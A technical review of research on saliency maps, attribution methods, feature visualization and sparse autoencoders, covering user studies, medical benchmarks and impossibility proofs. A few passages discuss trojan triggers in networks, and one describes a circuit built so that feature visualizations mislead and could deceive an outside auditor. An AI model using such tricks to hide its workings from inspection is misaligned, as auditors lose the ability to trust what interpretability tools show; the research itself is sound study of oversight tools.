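Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive. The other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The main test had four steps:

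1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the first 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

In a second test, participants saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

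Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 20) and on film reviews by 1 point (−9 to 11). None of the four other kinds of explanation had a significant effect on either dataset, although one that showed a similar stored example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the second test.

Even the LIME result may be due to chance. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on two datasets, and LIME's p-value on the income data was 0.014. If no method had any effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13 percent.

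One film review shows how LIME can fail. The model rated a sentence positive, then negative after an edit replaced three words. LIME had given each of those words a weight below 0.04 and attributed most of the rating to a constant of 0.91, so participants had no reason to expect the change.

Participants in this kind of experiment might also improve just by studying the same examples twice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving each person only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 per dataset passed the screening, or 30 per condition. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new pictures, which had no maps. They always chose between two classes:

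- huskies and wolves, which the network told apart by the background
- leaves from two plant families that are hard to distinguish by shape
- kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused

The table shows the accuracy of people who studied with maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied without them, combined over the three sessions. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

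| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous areas, found without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last session with huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84 percent of the network's answers, while people who had seen no maps predicted 63 percent. No method helped people predict the network's answers for foxes.

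Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. A viewer can easily guess the rule if the map marks snow, but if it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. In their data, maps were less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike. However, the fox result comes from a single pair of classes, so it doesn't show that maps are useless for ImageNet in general.

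### Deciding together with the model

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a network had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some groups also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Another group saw a map from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object without using the network. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label, as measured by the network's internal activations.

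These were the average accuracies on ImageNet and on pictures of 120 dog breeds:

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar pictures helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. If the network labels a bird "lorikeet" but the most similar lorikeets have colours that the bird lacks, the viewer can see that the label is wrong. A heat map often marks the main object whether or not the label is right.

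Both EP maps and similar pictures made people less accurate at judging the network's dog-breed labels. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the test pictures, half of them because Nguyen and colleagues had altered them to cause errors. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67 percent, higher than any group scored on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on unaltered pictures, weighting easy and hard ones by how common they are. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People shown the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and people shown maps reached up to 88.8 percent. People shown maps made without the network also beat the rule by at least 6 points, so much of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object. On dogs, people shown maps did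 worse than the rule, while people shown similar pictures did slightly better (82.9 against 81.1 percent).

A small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers also favoured similar pictures over Grad-CAM, by 76.7 to 68.0 percent.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help people recognize a model's wrong predictions. They ran 19 experiments with 50 participants each, testing Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. When shown Grad-CAM maps of bird pictures, participants believed 72 percent of the network's correct predictions and 67 percent of its wrong ones.

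In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. They chose correctly 71 percent of the time when the network was right, but only 26 percent when it was wrong. The maps therefore reflected the network's prediction but gave people almost no help in correcting it.

Kim and colleagues interpret participants' belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias. They had no group without explanations, so the experiments don't show how much of that belief the maps caused. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes the study for asking participants for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and for changing how two of the interpretable networks present their reasoning. The second objection does not affect the Grad-CAM results.

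Other evidence supports the concern about overreliance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Null effects were more common than benefits, and harmful effects were not unusual. The maps also led people to agree with predictions even when the predictions were wrong or uncertain. Effects varied widely within and between studies, which fits the different results for huskies, leaves and foxes.

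Other kinds of explanation can improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, for text-based logical reasoning problems, explanations written by a language model gave the best results of any support tested. The paper concludes that the best form of support depends on the task.

### Whether automated scores predict usefulness

Experiments with people are slow, so an automated score that predicted their results would help developers. Colin and colleagues compared how useful their six methods were with how well the methods scored on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative, since the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the best on deletion. Six methods on three datasets are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they do show that a method with a good deletion score may not produce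 useful maps.

Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also found little relationship between automated scores and people's performance. In the first study, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. But these scores measured how well a map matched the object's position, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so they don't add to the evidence against deletion.

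*HIVE* shows that people can misread even a faithful map. BagNet, one of the networks it tested, makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total, so the maps are part of its calculation. Participants who saw four of these maps for a bird picture only had to find the one with the most red to know the network's answer. They did so 50 percent of the time when the network was right and 30 percent when it was wrong, possibly because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

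Asking people which explanations they find helpful doesn't solve the problem either. Hase and Bansal had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated five earlier experiments with 14 AI models in place of the human participants, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. In one of the original experiments, 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data to make the model more accurate. A display that combined facts about the data with SHAP scores and decision rules worked best, and the display with only the scores and rules worked worst.

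For 12 of the 14 AI models, the ranking of these displays correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was reliably above zero for only five. With three displays, half of all possible rankings correlate positively, so 12 of 14 is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to experiments with people.

### Maps compared with radiologists' markings

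Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a disease is, even though the network learned only whether the disease is present. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared maps from eight methods with markings of collapsed lungs and pneumonia in two public collections of chest X-rays. The score, which is 1 for a perfect map, averages a map's precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the marking) over different levels of recall (the share of the marking that the map highlights).

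| Source of the location | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is a trivial baseline that gives every patient the same map. Yet only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, significantly beat it on either disease.

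XRAI also failed the randomization test, in which Arun and colleagues required the maps of the trained and random networks to differ as much as maps of two different X-rays do. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed. XRAI's maps still matched the markings better with trained weights than with random ones, so training contributed to its result.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared the performance of saliency maps and radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well human experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods.

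A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29 percent lower than the radiologists', and 66 percent lower for lung lesions. The rate was significantly lower on seven of the ten findings and not significantly different on the other three. Grad-CAM was significantly worse on five findings but better on two when measured by the overlap of the whole marked area. Radiologists often disagree about exact boundaries, and even their best average overlap was 0.72.

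Part of the gap comes from Grad-CAM's low resolution. Its map was a 14 × 14 grid stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 143 pixels in each direction. As one would expect, the maps did worse on small findings and complicated shapes.

### Whether the map or the model is at fault

When a saliency map misses the area a radiologist marked, either the network relied on something other than the disease or the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues are very worried about the second case, because a bad map might lead a hospital to reject a good model. They conclude that their results can't distinguish between the two causes.

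Altering the X-ray could help to tell them apart. Suppose a radiologist marks a lung lesion and the map marks a tube. An experimenter could replace the lesion and the tube, one at a time, with natural-looking tissue and compare the effects on the model's output with those of changing other areas of the same size.

| Replacing the lesion | Replacing the tube | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
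| Output falls | Little change | The map is wrong |
| Little change | Output falls | The model relies on the tube, and the map is right |
| Output falls | Output falls | The model uses both, and the map is incomplete |
| Little change | Little change | The model uses something else, or either feature is enough |

In the last case, replacing both at once would show whether either feature is enough. The results are convincing only if the altered X-rays resemble the ones the network was trained on, which is also a difficulty in removal tests.

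A map that matches the radiologist's marking needs the same check, because it may highlight the usual place for a disease even if the network's answer depends on a tag in the corner of the image.

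## Why a saliency map can differ from what the model computes

An experiment can show that a saliency map differs from what the model computes without showing why. For several methods, the difference comes from the formula used to calculate the map, so better software or more data would not remove it.

### Guided backpropagation partly redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when an experimenter scrambles a network's later layers. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains this with a small network whose weights are all random. The network slides filters over the image, applies a ReLU to each filter's output, and adds up the results in a final layer to give the class scores.

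Let y be one patch of the image, w a filter, and v the weight that connects the filter's unit at that patch to the class score. The unit is on only if w · y is positive. In an ordinary gradient map, every unit that is on adds v × w to the map at its patch. Guided backpropagation leaves out the units with a negative v.

Suppose the patch has two pixels, y = (1, 0), and four units are on:

| Filter w | Weight v | Added to the gradient map | Added to the guided map |
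|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | Nothing |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | Nothing |
| Total | | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation produces a brighter copy of each image patch because the filters that respond to a patch all point roughly towards it. When the method adds these filters up, their differences cancel and the patch remains. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough random filters, the guided map approximates the whole image, whichever class the user asks about. With the same filters, the ordinary gradient gives only noise.

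Small filters make it easy to produce a close copy. About 1,000 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a network where every unit takes the whole picture as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 small filters did.

The proof does not carry over directly to trained networks, whose first filters mostly detect edges. Patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This leaves an incomplete copy of the picture, which is easy to mistake for an explanation. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomized the layers after them, the guided map stayed almost the same. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed considerably but the guided map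 barely changed.

If this account is right, the guided map should change once the early layers are also randomized, because nothing then filters out the background. The 2018 randomization test seemed to show no change even then, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the test's software had kept the maps identical for the early layers. Guided backpropagation is still insensitive to the later layers, but a programming error caused part of its original failure.

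### How information from later layers disappears

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in other methods that change the backward pass. Their main example is the z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that sends back only positive contributions. With zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j, and [z]⁺ for z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ([zᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [zₖⱼ]⁺) Rⱼ

For a given image, each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The map is the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where the vector v selects the class to explain.

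Matrices of this kind pull different starting points together. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 percent to the other one. The table follows the relevance from two different classes:

| Layers passed | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
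| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) |

After five layers, the explanations of the two classes are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. For any starting vector v,

Cv = (γᵀv)c

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the later layers can only make the whole map stronger or weaker or flip its sign. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in strength.

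Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers also measured the effect. They replaced the relevance scores at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, sent each back to the input and compared the results. For most of the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

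This evidence avoids some of the objections to randomization tests, because the network keeps all its trained weights, only the class changes, and the proof does not depend on a similarity score. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most test pictures contain only one object, and because it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. They also say the problem may not matter for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features may be enough.

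The convergence proof requires matrices without negative entries, and the matrices behind an ordinary gradient have both signs. For example, a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1) keeps the two results perpendicular however often one applies it. Several groups of methods therefore escape:

- The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM use true derivatives.
- The basic LRP rule keeps negative contributions.
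- Occlusion, LIME and SHAP send nothing back through the layers.
- DeepLIFT, which sends back differences from a reference input, changes the backward pass but lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it converged too.

Some versions of LRP use the basic rule for the last layers and a rule like z⁺ for the convolutional ones. With this combination on VGG-16, the last layers could change the brightness of whole regions of the map but not the detail within them. Users therefore have more reason to trust which regions the map highlights than the fine lines inside those regions.

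### Class scores contain a part that predictions ignore

A gradient map depends on every layer, but it may still describe something that has no effect on the prediction. A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. However, the gradient of each score changes from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇g.

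A model might score two classes as f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = x₁. The gradient of f₁ is (2, 0), so the saliency map for f₁ marks only x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both scores changes the gradient of f₁ to (2, 5), which makes x₂ look more important than x₁. But the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−x₁)) in both cases, so x₂ does not affect it.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g, the term added equally to every class score. A user can keep g out of the map by explaining a probability or the difference between two class scores, because g cancels in both. Srinivas and Fleuret also advise measuring probabilities or accuracy in removal tests, because a drop in a raw score may come partly from g.

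Still, gradients of raw scores are often useful in practice. Yang and colleagues found that gradient maps located trojan triggers better when computed from raw scores than from probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible reason. If exp(f_c(x)) is treated as a measure of how typical the image x is of class c, the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, to make this measure match the real images of each class more closely. The gradient maps improved with a closer match and got worse with a poorer one.

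This would explain why a map can be sensible without showing how the network chose between classes. A feature can raise the score for a class and still make that class less probable, as the kite's wing did in the removal tests.

Some maps also depend on which numbers represent a picture's pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for MNIST digits, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Suppose the first network computes 2x for a single pixel. The second must compute 2x + 2, where x is now the shifted value, to give the same output. For a white pixel, gradient times input gives 2 × 1 = 2 in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. Integrated Gradients maps also differ if the baseline is 0 in both networks, because 0 means black in the first and white in the second. They agree if the baseline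 is black in both. Plain gradients are the same in both networks.

People can manipulate a saliency map independently of the model's predictions, so a reassuring map is weak evidence if whoever supplied the model had a reason to hide something.

### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot reveal

Integrated Gradients and SHAP depend on all the model's layers, and a user can apply them to probabilities. But they still cannot reliably show how the output would change if a feature changed a little, which users often want to know.

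Consider two models with one feature, f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with baseline 0 and input 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this difference, and there is only one feature, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give it a score of 1 in each model. Near the input, however, the models behave in opposite ways:

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
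|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

If x were a loan applicant's savings and the output were the chance of approval, saving a little more would raise that chance under f and lower it under g. The gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for f and 4 − 6 = −2 for g.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

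- Completeness, as above, with the average output if the baseline consists of many inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about.

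The proof works much like the example. It starts with two models that behave differently near the input, such as one whose output rises and one whose output falls. Away from the input, we can bend each model's function until both outputs differ from the baseline output by the same amount. Both models then get the same score, so anyone who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both.

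Let the specificity of a user's rule be its lowest chance of recognizing a rising model, over all the rising models, and let its sensitivity be its lowest chance of recognizing a falling one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the input can get completely different scores because they differ near the baseline.

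This theorem concerns what a user can infer from the output of a method such as SHAP, which satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as a proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee fails in the worst case, which leaves open whether the scores are informative for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a family of very simple models, one of which is f(x) = ax² − x at the input 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If half the baseline values are 0.8 and half are −0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1, while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31 percent of the time.

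They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and used the saliency scores to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did so on images. The image experiments are less relevant to everyday use because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people usually look at whole regions of a map.

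The theorem has several limits:

- In a linear model, all the methods tested recover the effect of changing a feature exactly.
- Gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change matters.
- The theorem does not cover questions about the baseline itself. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 correctly tells the user how much the output would fall if x returned to 0.

A user can also test many altered inputs and record the outputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would have a better than 90 percent chance of revealing whether changes of 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. The calculation assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for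 searching a whole photograph.

### One score per feature cannot express an interaction

Even a perfectly calculated score leaves out how features work together. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). AND outputs 1 only if both features are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The last column gives the interaction, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

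| Model | Neither present | One present | Both present | SHAP scores | Removing one feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | (½, ½) | Output falls by 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | 1 | (½, ½) | Output falls by ½ | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) | No change | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | Output rises by 1 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | No change | 0 |

AND, OR and the average have the same map, although AND requires both features, OR requires only one, and the average is half their sum. The map for XOR is blank because adding x₁ first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so the two effects cancel. Integrated Gradients also gives (0, 0) for XOR written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

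Occlusion distinguishes AND from OR, giving (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. But it also gives (0, 0) for a model that ignores both features.

A saliency map has too few scores to record how the model's output varies across all combinations of features. Two features have four combinations, one of which is the baseline. The outputs for the other three can each differ from the baseline's independently, and two scores cannot record three independent differences. With 20 features, there are 1,048,575 such differences and only 20 scores. Maps of other inputs recover some of the missing information. For example, at (1, 0), SHAP gives (0, 0) for AND and (1, 0) for OR.

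Casper and colleagues' green star trojan is a real example of an AND condition, because the star triggers it only in photographs of a wallet. A map that marked both the star and the wallet would be faithful, but it would not show the developer that both are needed.

A blank map can be more misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. They may have been right about those rules, but the inference is unsafe. In the XOR example, both Shapley values are exactly zero, yet removing either feature flips the output.

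*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For AND, a single score of 1 for the pair would show that the two features affect the output only together. Choosing the groups is difficult because the number of possible groups doubles with each added feature.

### Three kinds of fault

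A saliency map can be wrong, it can show something other than what the user wants to know, or it can be too coarse to describe how the model works. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

The z⁺ maps of the cat and the spaniel do not correctly explain how the network chooses between the two animals, because the maps barely depend on the layers that make that choice. Reading the maps more carefully does not help, so the user needs another method.

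The score of 1 for g(x) = 4x − 3x² correctly measures the change in output from the baseline. To find the effect of a small increase in x, someone can look at the gradient or simply try the increase. People also commonly make the opposite mistake of using gradients, which measure the effect of infinitesimal changes, when, as Madsen and colleagues point out, they usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent. Suppressor variables cause similar confusion between the model and the data, because the model uses them although they have no association with the label.

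Features that carry the same information can also make a saliency map differ from what the model computes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and two equally accurate models exist, one that computes x₁ and one that computes x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In this example, a stable ranking is the same for both models, so it must either be wrong about one of them or be incomplete, leaving the features tied. The two faithful rankings contradict each other only if the user reads them as claims about the data rather than about each model.

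For AND, the scores (½, ½) are correct Shapley values and may even be what the user asked for, but they are too coarse to show that the model needs both features. To find that out, the user has to test the features together or study the model's internal steps.

Defenders of saliency methods reply that each method is valid for the question it defines. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually "ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They say researchers should publish a map with the choices behind it, such as what represents a missing feature and which path or set of altered inputs the method uses.

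A saliency map can be defended as a correct answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind. This defence works when the user has misunderstood the question, and it also supports Shapley values as a legitimate summary of a complicated function. It is weaker for guided backpropagation. Any method correctly answers the question of what that method returns, so the defence is persuasive only if someone who had never heard of the method could want the answer. Occlusion meets this condition because it answers the question "How much would the score fall if this patch were grey?"

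Madsen and colleagues propose a way to check saliency scores. The user first specifies which changes to the input they care about, and the scores must then predict the effects of those changes within a chosen margin. The model must also have learned to handle inputs altered in that way. But a user who has specified the changes this precisely may be able to measure their effects by running the model on the altered inputs, without a saliency map.

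## The same tests applied to feature visualizations and sparse autoencoders

A saliency map cannot describe how a network combines features, so many researchers have turned to tools that examine the network's internal units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this approach to the use of brain imaging in cognitive science. Many explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs, and measurements from inside the system might rule some out.

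*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. Analyses of neural networks can produce similar false discoveries. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a simple classifier uses the internal activations of a BERT language model with random weights to predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) had already criticized both saliency methods and studies of single neurons for relying on intuition instead of claims that an experiment could refute.

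### Whether a synthetic image shows what a unit responds to

Feature visualization constructs an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or output. In the trojan benchmark, it helped people name some planted triggers. Researchers also use it to explain what a unit detects in ordinary photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this use.

They reasoned that a good synthetic image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat. At each layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, they measured the rank correlation s between the activations for two pictures and calculated

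score = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_synthetic compares a photograph with the synthetic image for its class, s_same compares two photographs of one class, and s_different compares photographs of different classes. If these correlations were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does, and a score of 0 means it resembles the photograph no more closely than a photograph of a different class does.

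The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a synthetic image may differ from a photograph in low-level features such as textures, so the result matters less for the earliest layers than for the middle ones. They tested only one visualization method on the output units of one network. An image that takes an unusual path through a network can still contain a feature that strongly affects the output, which may be why the method helped with some trojans.

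Geirhos and colleagues also built networks with deliberately misleading visualizations. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. The altered output unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to donuts when the input is synthetic. Feature visualization then shows a donut, although the unit responds only to feathers in photographs. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A company could use such a circuit to deceive an outside auditor.

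Even without deception, people can learn little about a unit's other responses from what activates it most. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions x¹⁰ and x^(1/10) have the same minimum, 0 at x = 0, and the same maximum, 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.93. Geirhos and colleagues proved that someone who knows only which inputs produce a unit's minimum and maximum activations, and the values of those activations, cannot reliably tell whether its response to another input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Like the impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this is a worst-case result and does not show how often visualizations mislead people about real networks. The researchers recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

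### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and scored

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so even a perfect description of one unit may be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the mixture. Researchers record the activations x of one layer of a language model on a large amount of text, and train a small network with two parts:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b′

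The encoder computes how active each feature j is (zⱼ). The decoder adds up the features' directions dⱼ, weighted by their activity, to reconstruct x. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes activity, so the SAE tends to use few features at a time. Suppose x = (1, 1), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two can reconstruct x together with activities of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. The third can reconstruct x alone with an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, so its loss is lower. Other versions limit the number of active features directly, such as TopK, which keeps only the k most active features for each input.

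Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use indirect measures of an SAE's quality:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.
- Automated interpretability tests whether a feature is easy to describe. One language model writes a description from texts that strongly activate the feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active.
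- Sparse probing looks for the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can do so from that feature alone.
- Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

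Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the 2018 randomization test to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
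- the same kind of random model, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers, so that the same word never looked the same twice

On the largest model, automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smaller models, random versions scored lower than trained ones. Reconstruction scores were often similar for trained and random versions.

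The control suggests where the interpretable features in a random model come from. A random network still represents the word "Tuesday" in the same way at the input each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "Tuesday", and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues show how such structure can survive random processing. If an activation is a sum of a few features plus noise, x = Dz + ε, multiplying by a random matrix M gives

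Mx = (MD)z + Mε

The directions have changed from D to MD, but the same few entries of z are active. Real networks also contain steps such as ReLUs, and in simulations these random steps preserved the sparse structure or made it more pronounced.

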